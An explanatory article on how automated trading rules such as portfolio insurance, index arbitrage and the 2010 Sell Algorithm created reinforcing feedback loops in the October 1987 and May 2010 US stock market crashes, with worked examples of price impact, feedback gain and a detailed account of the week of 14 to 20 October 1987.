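# Feedback loops among automated trading strategies in the crashes of October 1987 and May 2010

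## What is a feedback loop between trading strategies?

The US stock market crashes of October 1987 and May 2010 are standard examples of automated trading strategies reacting to price moves they had helped to cause. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Over the four trading days ending that day, the index fell 31% and US shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, described some institutions that sold mechanically as prices fell and others that sold because they expected the first group to sell.

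The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted little more than half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program, since known as the Sell Algorithm, to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official chronology, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, prices fell rapidly until 2:45 and had nearly returned to their earlier level by 3:08.

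### The order book and price impact

Modern exchanges match trades through an order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders. A trader willing to wait posts a limit order, for example to buy 200 shares at $10.00 or less. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which the exchange matches with waiting orders on the other side, best price first. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) reproduces an order book for Microsoft shares with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a spread of less than a cent. For a large order, the spread matters less than market depth, the quantity available near the current price.

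Suppose these buy orders are waiting for some share:

| Buy price | Shares wanted | Shares wanted, depth halved |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 100 |
| $9.98 | 300 | 150 |
| $9.95 | 500 | 250 |
| $9.90 | 400 | 200 |

A market order to sell 600 shares uses up the 200 at $10.00 and the 300 at $9.98, then takes 100 of those at $9.95. The seller gets about $9.98 on average, and the bid falls 0.5%, to $9.95. With half the depth, the same order uses up three price levels and part of the fourth, and the bid falls 1%, to $9.90, even though the company and the seller are the same.

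That percentage is the order's price impact. A market is liquid, or has high liquidity, when traders can buy or sell large amounts with little price impact.

Much of the depth comes from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. On the New York Stock Exchange in 1987, a single dealer, the specialist, had the sole right to make the market in a given share. In return, the specialist had to keep trading orderly by buying and selling from inventory. The electronic futures market of 2010 imposed no such duty. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions briefly, did much of the market making there by choice. Like most market makers, they keep their inventories small because they intend to resell what they buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net inventory of all such intermediaries in the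 contract never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days that included the crash, while the Sell Algorithm set out to sell 75,000.

Both crashes also involved index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. They let an investor trade the whole market in one transaction, with lower costs and a smaller deposit than a basket of shares requires. In 1987 a typical day's futures trading in Chicago represented about twice the value of the shares traded in New York. The 2010 crash centred on the E-mini, an electronically traded S&P 500 future worth $50 times the index.

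A stock index future should cost nearly the same as the shares in the index, after allowing for interest and dividends. Index arbitrage keeps the two prices close. When futures become too cheap, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the shares, which closes the gap but also moves the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

### Local rules

Here, a local rule is a trading rule that reacts only to what its owner can observe: the price, recent trading volume, and the owner's inventory. Examples include portfolio insurance, which sells as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a floor, and the Sell Algorithm, which aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume. A stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, is also a local rule. A program that reacts only to the price cannot distinguish a fall that follows bad news from one that follows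 another program's selling, so it responds to both in the same way.

A trading rule creates feedback when the trades it triggers change the market conditions it responds to. Investors who buy on value buy more as a share gets cheaper, and their buying supports the price. This is negative feedback, because the response opposes the move. A rule that sells because the price fell pushes it down further, which is positive feedback. "Positive" here means reinforcing rather than beneficial, and such a loop can drive prices up as well as down. O'Neill's *Market Structures, Trading Strategies, and Feedback* models the 1987 market this way, with value trading as a compensating loop and portfolio insurance as a reinforcing one.

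Leveraged exchange-traded funds give a simple numerical example of a positive-feedback rule. Each fund promises a multiple, say double, of a share's daily return. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a fund with 100 of investors' money and 100 of borrowing, which gives it 200 of exposure to the share. If the share falls 10%, the holding is worth 180, the debt is still 100, and the investors own 80. To offer double the return again the next day, the fund needs an exposure of 160, so it must sell 20 before the close. The manager has almost no discretion over this trade. Funds that bet against the share add to the selling, because they must also sell after a fall. A fund of the same size that promises minus two times the return must sell 60.

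### The feedback gain

How much damage such rules do depends on how much they sell and on how far that selling moves the price. Suppose that a 1% fall leads the traders who follow these rules to sell k units (a unit could be $1 billion of shares), and that each unit sold lowers the price by λ percent. Then every 1% fall brings a further fall of kλ percent. That number is the feedback gain:

g = kλ

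Now let some piece of news lower the price by s percent. The rules sell ks units, and the price drops by another gs percent. This second drop sets off sales of its own, which take off g²s percent, and so on. The total fall is

s + gs + g²s + … = s(1 + g + g² + …) = s/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1.

If the total fall is x, the news accounts for s of it and the rules for gx, so x = s + gx. Solving for x gives the same result, s/(1 − g). The loop is therefore responsible for a share g of the whole fall.

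For an initial shock of 2%:

| Gain g | First round adds | Second round adds | Third round adds | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60% | 0.18% | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.20% | 0.72% | 0.43% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.80% | 1.62% | 1.46% | 20% |

Raising the gain from 0.3 to 0.6 deepens the fall by about two percentage points, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 deepens it by fifteen. The fall also takes longer to play out at a higher gain. At 0.3, the shock and one round of selling produce nine-tenths of the fall, while at 0.9 it takes the shock and 21 rounds.

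At g = 1 each round is as large as the one before, and above 1 each is larger, so the sum has no limit and the linear model has no stable end point. The loop no longer stops the fall by itself. Actual prices stop falling because sellers run out of things to sell, buyers decide that the price is absurd, or the exchange halts trading.

Value investors buy when prices fall, so their trades enter the formula with the opposite sign. If they buy b units for each 1% fall, the gain is (k − b)λ. When b is larger than k, the gain is negative and their buying offsets part of the shock. With a gain of g = −0.5, a 2% shock ends as a fall of 1.3%. The same amount of programmed selling can therefore be harmless in one week and dangerous in another, depending on who is ready to buy.

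Researchers have derived this expression for several markets. Zhao derives it for the Korean leveraged funds on Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix that opened in May 2026, with λ as the price impact at the closing auction and k as the funds' obligatory trading. Zhao calculates that the loop raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100.0% to 136.7% over nine weeks. The lower figure is the model's result when the funds' size is set to zero, so it depends on the model being right. *Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) models dealers who hedge options by trading the underlying share. It also divides the shock by one minus the gain, with instability starting at a gain of 1.

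Treating these quantities as constants is a simplification, especially for k. Stop-loss orders bunch at particular levels, so a falling price may trigger few of them before it reaches a cluster. Bainier, Fyon and colleagues model this case in *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026). In their model, a cascade occurs when price impact times newly triggered sales exceeds 1 at the current price. Traders set their stop-loss levels relative to a moving average of past prices. A slow decline lowers the average, and the stop-loss levels with it, so it triggers few sales, whereas a fast decline of the same size can start a cascade. They have not yet applied the model to market data.

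λ also depends on the size of the order. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years and found that average price impact grows with roughly the square root of volume. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Each extra unit of selling therefore moves the price less than the last, which works against runaway loops, and Zhao finds that with a curve of this general shape the amplification stays finite at any gain. But the eight-year average mostly reflects days when new buy orders refilled the book, so it is a poor guide to an hour when they stopped coming.

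### When market makers withdraw

A thinner order book can deepen a fall even when the selling rules stay the same. In the earlier example, halving the book's depth doubled the price move from the same sale. In a market with k = 0.6 and λ = 1, a 2% shock ends as a 5% fall. If market makers cancel some of their buy orders and λ rises to 1.5, the gain rises to 0.9 and the same shock ends as a 20% fall. If λ doubles to 2, the gain is 1.2 and the formula no longer applies.

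Market makers have reasons to withdraw at this moment. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by Huang and Wang (2008) in which staying in the market constantly is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden excess of sell orders. Once they reach that capacity, they buy more only after prices fall enough to compensate them for the risk. A market maker who withdraws because inventory is high and prices are jumping is also following a local rule. By prompting the withdrawal, the fall in prices makes the next sale more damaging.

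This pattern appears in both crashes. In 1987, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, some market makers cut back because they feared that a clearinghouse (the body that guarantees trades) or a large investment bank might default. The Task Force described an "illusion of liquidity", in which portfolio insurers had planned around market depth that existed only while few people needed it. In 2010, at 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the buy-side depth at the start of the day.

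### Coupled loops

So far there has been one market and one loop. With two, a fall in the first can set off selling in the second, and the other way round. Write g₁ and g₂ for the two markets' own gains, c₁₂ for the further fall in market 1 that follows a 1% fall in market 2, and c₂₁ for the reverse. Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, gives the gain of the pair as

G = (g₁ + g₂)/2 + √[((g₁ − g₂)/2)² + c₁₂c₂₁]

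When the markets are alike, G is the own gain plus the cross gain. Two markets with own gains of 0.6 and no cross gains are each stable, and a 2% shock to either ends as a 5% move. With cross gains of 0.5 in both directions, G is 1.1, so the rounds no longer die out. Measuring each market's own gain separately would not reveal this instability.

Woo's example uses smaller numbers, with own gains of 0.35 and cross gains of 0.30, which make G 0.65. That is below 1, but Woo derives a stricter limit for leveraged funds, because other investors correct most of the closing price error overnight and the funds must respond to that price move the next day. If 88% of the error disappears overnight, the limit is 0.56. At a gain of 0.35, each day's error is about a third the size of the last, with the opposite sign, so the errors die away. At 0.65, each error is one and a half times the size of the last,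 and prices swing more widely every day. Woo simulated 500 price paths of 250 days for this pair of markets. A monitor that checked each market's own gain against a threshold of 0.5 rated every path safe, while one that estimated the joint gain flagged every path.

The Korean data support only part of this. Woo estimates SK Hynix's own gain at 0.42 from prices alone and at 0.61 using a calibration from Zhao, and finds that the Hynix funds' trading affected Samsung's closing price, with little effect in the other direction. G depends on the product of the two cross gains, so a spillover in one direction leaves it unchanged. Woo's estimates of the joint gain, 0.61 to 0.64 in the main specification, are statistically indistinguishable from Hynix's gain alone. By a conservative estimate, about 41% of the variance in Samsung's closing price error still came from Hynix. The data cover only 56 to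 60 trading days after the funds' launch, and the same method found no coupling among comparable US funds, whose closing auctions are far deeper. Joint instability in leveraged funds has therefore been shown in equations and simulations but not yet observed in a market.

Research on banks supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) reviews stress tests in which losses spread through defaults between banks and through forced sales of assets that several banks hold. When those assets are sufficiently correlated, the two channels together may bring down the system even if neither alone would cause a large cascade.

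In 1987, index arbitrage linked the two markets, index futures in Chicago and shares in New York. Arbitrage by itself is negative feedback, since it shrinks the gap between the two prices. O'Neill shows how it can still complete a positive feedback loop. Portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell shares, and share prices drop. If too few other investors are buying in New York, the drop lowers the value of the insured portfolios, and the insurers have to sell futures again.

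## Why did portfolio insurance have to sell as prices fell?

Portfolio insurance imitated a put option, and the imitation worked only if the investor sold after each fall in the market. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. Ignoring the price of the put, someone who owns shares worth $100 and a put with a strike of $90 keeps any gain but cannot end up with less than $90.

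Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, realised in September 1976 that a put works like an insurance policy, according to the South China Morning Post. But puts were expensive, and exchanges did not offer one to suit every portfolio. Leland and a colleague, Mark Rubinstein, devised a trading rule that would give the same protection by moving money between shares and Treasury bills. According to *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), John O'Brien, who developed products for the brokerage A. G. Becker, heard the two professors explain the rule at a symposium in October 1979. Becker thought it too complex, so the three founded their own firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, which opened in February 1981. Its first corporate clients entrusted it with $5 million or $10 million each. In March 1984 Manville put its entire $350 million pension fund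 into the program, and many other corporate pension funds followed. J. P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan soon sold competing versions.

### Copying a put option

The method came from Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 option-pricing paper, which showed that a changing mix of shares and cash can produce the same payoff as an option. *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) gives an example of an investor who has $1,000 and wants to finish with at least $900. A share costs $10, its price will rise or fall by 10% in each of two periods, and cash earns no interest.

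The investor buys 68.97 shares and keeps the other $310 in cash. If the price falls to $9, the rule is to sell half the shares, leaving 34.48 shares and $621 in cash. If the price then falls to $8.10, the investor has $900, compared with $869 without the sale. If it recovers to $9.90 instead, the investor has $962. If the price rises to $11 in the first period, the investor puts all the cash into shares and holds 97.18 of them. In every case, the investor finishes with $900 or the value of 97.18 shares, whichever is greater, which is what 97.18 shares and a put on them would have paid.

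The Black-Scholes formula covers prices that move continuously. To copy one share plus one put, the investor holds N(d₁) shares and keeps the rest of the money in bills, where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

S is the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate, σ the share's annual volatility and T the number of years left. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d₁ into a number between 0 and 1.

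When the price is far above the strike, the put will probably expire unused, so the share and put together behave like a share and N(d₁) is close to 1. When the price is far below the strike, the owner will almost certainly exchange the share for K dollars, so the pair behaves like cash and N(d₁) is close to 0. As the price falls, the pair becomes more like cash, so the copy has to sell shares to keep matching it.

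With a strike of $90, one year to run, volatility of 20% and interest of 5%, two quick falls of 10% have this effect:

| Share price | Shares held | Part of the holding sold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.81 | – |
| $90 | 0.64 | 21% |
| $81 | 0.43 | 33% |

The second fall requires a larger sale than the first, even though fewer shares remain. Bookstaber (2017), who ran Morgan Stanley's portfolio insurance programs, describes this in *The Crash of 1987*. The nearer a portfolio came to its floor, the more its manager had to sell for the same move in the market.

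### The constant-proportion rule

A later version did without option theory. Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, an article first published in 1988, state the rule as

exposure = m × (portfolio value − floor)

Exposure is the amount held in shares, the cushion is the amount by which the portfolio exceeds its floor, and m is a multiplier greater than 1. Suppose a portfolio is worth 100, with a floor of 80 and m = 3. The cushion is 20, so the investor holds 3 × 20 = 60 in shares and the other 40 in bills. If shares fall 10%, the shares are worth 54, the portfolio 94 and the cushion 14. The investor can now hold only 3 × 14 = 42 in shares, so must sell 12, or about 22% of the remaining shares.

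More generally, the required sale is

sale = (m − 1) × percentage fall × value of shares before the fall

With m = 3, each 1% fall requires the sale of about 2% of the holding. Option-based programs sold at a similar rate. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms reported that a typical model called for selling more than 20% after a 10% fall. In Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a review for the British government, Leland also gave 2% for each 1% as a common figure. These are percentages of the insured shares. The 12 sold in the example is only 12% of the whole portfolio.

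After a fall, an investor with m = 1 sells nothing, and one with m below 1 buys. Perold and Sharpe's example is an investor who keeps 60% of a $100 portfolio in shares, which corresponds to m = 0.6 and a floor of zero. After a 10% fall, this investor buys $2.40 of shares. Insured investors need buyers like this, but it takes five such portfolios to absorb the $12 sale from one insured portfolio of the same size.

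Selling after falls and buying after rises loses money even when the market ends where it began. If the market in the example above returns to its starting level after the sale, the 42 in shares grows to 46.7, and with 52 in bills the portfolio is worth 98.7. The loss of 1.3 is in effect the insurance premium. Nobody knows this premium in advance, because it depends on how much prices swing, whereas the price of a traded put is known when it is bought.

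### What the strategy assumed

The protection depended on being able to sell as prices fell. Perold and Sharpe point out that the floor is at risk if the market falls by more than 1/m, or a third when m = 3, before the investor can trade. Trading is continuous in the option formula, but Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches, because constant adjustment took too much time and money. According to Bookstaber, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein sent its clients instructions at the start of each day, so a fall one afternoon could produce a large block of orders the next morning.

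The strategy also needed low trading costs. During the week of the crash, Bookstaber found that the spread on S&P 500 futures had grown to a dollar or more, about 20 times its normal size. A human trader might have waited for it to narrow, but Leland writes that the algorithm at first did not respond to trading costs.

Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, conceded that prices had stopped moving continuously and trading costs had risen in the crash. He maintained that most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum. One exception was San Diego Gas & Electric, which told the Los Angeles Times that its $350 million pension portfolio had lost 17% to 20% under a program designed to limit losses to 5%. "You cannot hedge in markets where you cannot transact," O'Brien told the paper.

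Both assumptions relied on a third, that the investor's own sales were too small to move the market. That was reasonable for a single pension fund, but once many funds followed the same rule, their combined selling could cause the sudden price drops and high trading costs that the formula left out.

Portfolio insurance also increased the amount of stock that pension funds might have to sell. According to the Task Force, funds that adopted it typically put more of their money into shares during the rising market, because an "illusion of liquidity" led them to expect that they could get out quickly. The Task Force thought this buying helped push prices up before the crash.

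### Selling futures instead of shares

When index futures began trading in 1982, Leland and Rubinstein adapted their program to use them. In the constant-proportion example, the fund could keep all 54 of its shares and sell index futures worth 12. If the market fell further, the gain on the futures would offset the loss on 12 of the shares, so the fund would have the same exposure as if it held only 42.

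Portfolio insurers traded futures instead of shares partly because futures cost less to trade. According to the Task Force, several of the largest insurers also had authority to trade only futures and had no access to their clients' shares. These firms could not switch to selling shares when futures became unusually cheap. Much of the selling therefore reached the futures market first, and reached the stock market only through index arbitrage.

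### Hidden selling plans

A copied put also gives other traders less information than a traded one. Grossman argued this in a paper dated August 1987, two months before the crash. When many investors buy traded puts, they drive up the price, and some then decide that protection is too expensive. Traders with spare capital can infer from the high price that many shareholders plan to sell if the market falls, and that buying at that point should be profitable. If investors copy the put instead, other traders have no such price to observe, and the investors' orders appear only after the market has fallen.

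In Grossman's model, potential buyers have to decide in advance how much capital to keep available, since money invested in mortgages, for example, is hard to withdraw at short notice. Suppose half the time most investors use portfolio insurance and half the time none do, and potential buyers cannot tell which. They set aside an amount that suits the average. This money is not needed when nobody is insured, but it is too little when most investors are, so prices then fall further than they would have if the buyers had known.

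Insured investors do not know how many others are using the strategy. The cost of copying a put option rises with volatility, and volatility rises as more investors copy puts. An investor who estimates the cost from past volatility will therefore underestimate it if many others have just adopted the strategy.

Grossman did not claim that portfolio insurance had already made prices more volatile. He thought potential buyers could learn how common the strategy was by watching volatility, provided that its use changed slowly. But the Task Force found that the assets under portfolio insurance had more than quadrupled during 1987.

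Some insurers tried to make their plans public. Kidder Peabody, a broker for Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, used "sunshine trading", announcing large futures orders in advance to give buyers time to gather. According to Grossman, it did not announce them fully because doing so might have broken exchange rules against prearranged trades. He proposed that exchanges publish the total buy and sell orders waiting at each price, including stop-loss orders, so that traders could see in advance how much selling a fall would trigger.

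Portfolio insurance was public knowledge before the crash. Carlson cites a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October 1987 that reported fears that it could turn a decline into a rout. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors in the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, suggests that it made price-triggered selling easier to understand, and so easier for other traders to offset. But Leland recalls that most market participants were only vaguely aware of the strategy's total size and trading requirements. The Task Force also found that some traders who expected the selling sold ahead of the insurers rather than offsetting it, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

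Leland cites a later sale as evidence that disclosure helps. One year after the crash, the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company Nippon T&T in a single day, with a negligible effect on the price. Buyers knew that the government was selling because of a privatisation policy, not because of bad news about the company. The comparison with portfolio insurance is imperfect because the government was selling a fixed amount, so buyers did not have to worry that a lower price would bring more selling.

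### The scale of the strategy and its gain

The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stock at the time of the crash. The Los Angeles Times reported an estimate of $61 billion, about half of it under programs that Leland O'Brien Rubinstein managed or licensed. Leland's own estimate is $70 billion to $100 billion. These figures are roughly 2% to 3% of a stock market worth about $3.5 trillion.

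The strength of the feedback depended on how much of this the rules would sell after a fall. At 2% for each 1% fall, $60 billion of insured shares implies sales of $1.2 billion. Multiplying that by price impact gives the feedback gain. The table uses price impacts of 0.25% and 0.5% for each $1 billion sold, which are illustrative values, not estimates for 1987. The $15 billion row shows a quarter of the Task Force's lower figure. If that figure is right, $15 billion is roughly the most that investors could have insured at the start of the year.

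| Insured shares | Sales per 1% fall | Gain at 0.25% impact | Gain at 0.5% impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0.3 billion | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.45 | 0.9 |

At the higher impact, a 2% shock grows into a total fall of 2.4% with $15 billion insured, 5% with $60 billion and 20% with $90 billion. The size of the fall therefore depends more on where the true amount lies in the Task Force's range of $60 billion to $90 billion than on the growth from $15 billion to $60 billion.

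But selling in response to price falls may have grown less than insured assets did. Shiller argues that portfolio insurance largely formalised what cautious investors already did, and that some of its clients would have sold after a fall anyway. In his survey of institutional investors just after the crash, 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some kind of stop-loss policy, which also triggers selling when prices fall.

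The calculation also assumes that insurers sell the full amount at once. An insurer who sells more slowly than the model requires temporarily lowers the gain, but still has the remaining shares or futures to sell the next day.

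## What happened from 14 to 20 October 1987?

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms used records of individual trades in New York and Chicago to reconstruct the five trading days around the crash. The Dow had fallen from a record 2,722 on 25 August 1987 to about 2,505 on Tuesday 13 October, as rising interest rates made bonds more attractive than shares. By midday on Tuesday 20 October, it was just above 1,700.

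### The first three days

At 8:30 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 14 October, the US government announced that the August trade deficit was $15.7 billion, about $1.5 billion more than traders expected. Currency traders sold dollars. Bond traders feared that a weaker dollar would raise inflation, so they sold Treasury bonds, and the yield on 30-year bonds passed 10% for the first time in two years. Members of a House of Representatives committee were also filing a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. Speculators who held shares in likely takeover targets began to sell them.

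After these sellers responded to the news, many others sold in response to prices. The opening fall took the Dow below its September low of 2,480, which traders who follow chart patterns treated as a signal to sell. Soon after noon, portfolio insurers sold index futures, and futures became cheap compared with shares. Index arbitrageurs responded by buying futures and selling about $300 million of shares within an hour, almost a quarter of the trading in New York. The Dow fell 45 points in that hour and 95 over the day.

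Arbitrageurs could sell whole baskets of shares this quickly because the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT) sent orders electronically to the specialists on the New York trading floor.

On Thursday, insurers sold another $380 million of futures in the first half hour, partly because those that ran their models once a day were just starting to respond to Wednesday's fall. Running the model daily spares an insurer needless trades when prices swing up and down, but leaves it a day behind when prices fall for several days. The Dow recovered almost all its losses by 3:30 p.m., then dropped 53 points in the last half hour as insurers and others sold futures and arbitrageurs sold shares.

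On Friday, some options traders began to sell futures, as portfolio insurers were doing, because they could not hedge with new options. Several index options were about to expire, and after two days of falling prices, few of the available options had a strike near the current market level. Portfolio insurers also sold more than on either of the previous two days, and the Dow lost 108 points, its largest one-day point fall up to then. In the last half hour, index arbitrage and other sales of share baskets made up 45% of the selling in New York.

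The table covers the five trading days. The futures figures come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, which could identify the sellers behind 65% to 78% of each day's volume. The insurers' share is their percentage of those identified sales, excluding sales by market makers on the Chicago floor.

| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share | Arbitrageurs' futures purchases |
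|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | −95 | $0.53 billion | 14% | $1.31 billion |
| Thu 15 October | −58 | $0.97 billion | 19% | $0.72 billion |
| Fri 16 October | −108 | $2.12 billion | 26% | $1.71 billion |
| Mon 19 October | −508 | $4.04 billion | 43% | $1.58 billion |
| Tue 20 October | +102 | $2.82 billion | 38% | $0.12 billion |

Arbitrageurs bought more than twice as many futures on Wednesday as insurers sold, so much of the selling they passed on to New York that day must have come from other traders. By Monday, they were buying less than half as many as insurers sold. The Task Force thought arbitrage had spread the selling from futures to shares but had not started it. It noted that arbitrage was heaviest when share prices moved most. That timing is consistent with the Task Force's account but does not prove it, and the US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that portfolio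 insurance and arbitrage had driven prices down in this way.

### The weekend overhang

By Friday's close, the market had fallen about 10%. Even if portfolio insurance covered only $60 billion, the low estimate, the models required at least $12 billion of sales. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion, so they had more than $8 billion left to sell on Monday even if prices fell no further. The Task Force described one extreme case, in which a client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday and the adviser told it over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares.

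A few mutual fund groups had a similar problem. They had made it easy for customers to withdraw money, and Friday's withdrawals exceeded the funds' sales of stock by $750 million. The funds owed these customers Friday's closing prices, whatever they got for the stock on Monday.

Other traders could foresee much of this selling. The Task Force called them aggressive trading-oriented institutions, a group that included hedge funds, investment banks and a small number of pension funds and money managers. They understood roughly how the insurers' rules worked and could see that the insurers were behind schedule. They could sell ahead of the insurers and buy back later without judging what shares were worth, as long as they were confident that the insurers would have to sell.

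It is hard to tell how much this anticipatory selling added to the fall. Four of these institutions sold over $600 million of shares on Friday, when trading $10 million on a normal day made an investor an active trader. But trading-oriented investors as a whole bought heavily too. On Friday they sold $1.4 billion of shares and bought $1.1 billion, and on Monday they sold $2.6 billion of futures and bought $4.5 billion. Someone who sells early and buys back the same day adds equally to both totals, so how far prices fell in between cannot be worked out from the daily totals.

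Over the weekend, Treasury Secretary James Baker appeared to warn West Germany that the United States might let the dollar fall. By midday on Monday, the London market was down 10%. One US mutual fund group sold about $90 million of shares in London to get ahead of the selling it expected in New York.

### Monday morning: a false price gap

When the New York Stock Exchange opened at 9:30 a.m. on 19 October, DOT already held almost $500 million of orders to sell at any available price. Half of them came from index arbitrageurs. Many specialists had far more sellers than buyers and delayed the start of trading in their shares. According to SEC figures that Carlson quotes, 95 of the S&P 500 shares, with 30% of the index's value, had still not opened at 10:00. The futures market had opened on time, and portfolio insurers sold almost $400 million of futures in its first half hour.

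The heads of the New York and Chicago exchanges, John Phelan and Leo Melamed, discussed the selling. Neither could stop the insurers or the arbitrageurs while both markets were open (Financial History, 2018).

The late openings distorted the price index that arbitrageurs relied on. An index uses the most recent price of each share, which for an unopened share was Friday's close. Suppose an index stood at 280 on Friday and every share is now worth 10% less, so that the true value is 252. If shares with 30% of the index's value have not opened, the published figure is

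0.7 × 252 + 0.3 × 280 = 260.4

Futures trading at 252 then look 8.4 points too cheap, although they are correctly priced. On Monday morning, futures appeared to be 10 to 17 points below the index, when they should have been about one point above it. An arbitrageur able to trade at those prices would have earned an annualised return of 47%.

Arbitrageurs knew that many shares had not opened, but they still believed that the gap was real and that prices were heading much lower. Normally they would have sold shares and bought futures at the same time. Many now sold only the shares, planning to buy futures later at a lower price, so the futures market lost buying that would have supported it. The apparent gap also discouraged ordinary buyers by making shares look overpriced.

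Specialists eventually opened their shares at much lower prices, in line with the futures. The arbitrageurs found that they had sold for less than they expected and that there was no gap left to profit from. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy the futures they still needed. One large foreign investor also bought $218 million of futures to close out earlier bets on a fall, while insurers temporarily sold less. Futures rose from 254 to 265.5 by 11:40. That put them above the share index for the only time that day, so for almost an hour arbitrageurs sold futures and bought shares in New York instead, about $110 million worth.

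### Thirteen waves of selling

The rally ended at about 11:40. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow had fallen from 2,140 to 1,950 and futures had lost 14.5%. During that time, insurers sold about 10,000 futures contracts, worth $1.3 billion, and roughly $900 million of shares.

One institution made many of the share sales. It had relied on futures until about 10:30, when it also began to sell shares through DOT. Futures had become so cheap that selling shares looked like the better deal. It sold thirteen baskets of almost $100 million each, for a total of just under $1.1 billion, before stopping at about 2:00. Financial History identifies the seller as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, acting for General Motors, and gives the size of each basket as 2 million shares.

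A few portfolio insurers could sell either futures or shares. The futures discount (the amount by which futures are cheaper than the shares) gave them a reason to sell shares in New York instead of futures. This was a second way for selling to spread from the futures market to the stock market, and unlike arbitrage it involved no matching purchase of futures. Over the whole of Monday, arbitrageurs sold $1.7 billion of shares through DOT. Other basket sales came to $2.3 billion, and the Task Force attributed most of these to insurers who had switched from futures.

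The selling was also concentrated in time. *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988) reported that insurers and arbitrageurs accounted for more than 40% of trading in S&P 500 shares between 1:00 and 2:00 p.m., and for more than 60% in three separate ten-minute periods. Program trading of all kinds made up only 21% of the day's volume in those shares. Daily totals therefore understate how much a specialist had to absorb at the worst moments.

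Ruder was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and his remarks that day may have prompted selling. At 1:09 p.m. a news service reported that he had said he would be interested at some point in discussing a very temporary trading halt with the New York exchange. According to Carlson, traders reportedly worried that a closure would trap them in their positions, and sold while they could. The SEC had denied any such discussions by 1:25, but futures fell from 255 to 227 between 1:15 and 2:05. It is uncertain how much of this fall was due to the rumour, because a single insurer also sold about $700 million of shares and futures between 1:30 and 2:00.

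### The two markets separate

DOT was failing by early afternoon. Brokers entered orders for 396 million shares that day, more than the mechanical printers at some trading posts could handle, and orders for 112 million of those shares were never filled. Most of the unfilled orders had price limits, but the delays also affected orders to sell immediately. Arbitrageurs who bought futures immediately could no longer know when the matching share sales would go through, or at what price. Many of them stopped trading after about 2:00 p.m.

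At first this helped New York. The thirteen-basket seller had stopped at about the same time, and the Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45. But when arbitrageurs stopped selling shares, they also stopped buying futures, while portfolio insurers kept selling them. In the last hour and a half of futures trading, a few insurers sold another 6,000 contracts, worth $660 million. Futures fell as much as 20 points below the share index.

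Share prices soon followed the futures price down, even with little arbitrage to push them. Investors in New York could see the futures price on their screens, and many took the large discount as a sign that shares would fall further, so they stopped buying. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738.

In the two-market model, the cross gain did not fall to zero when arbitrage failed, because share buyers were still reacting to the futures price. The failure also removed arbitrageurs' purchases of futures, which had been slowing the fall in futures prices. Information connected the two markets most closely when traders could no longer use arbitrage to bring their prices together.

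Market makers gave limited support. New York specialists bought a net $486 million of shares on Monday, mostly early in the day, while insurers alone sold more than $1.7 billion there. In the Task Force's sample of 31 shares, specialists generally traded against the price trend in 18, reinforced it in eight, and took only small positions in the other five. The independent traders who made the market on the Chicago floor bought a net $221 million of futures, about 1% of volume, and stopped buying into falling prices after 2:30 p.m. Some dealers in shares that traded outside the exchanges did not answer their telephones.

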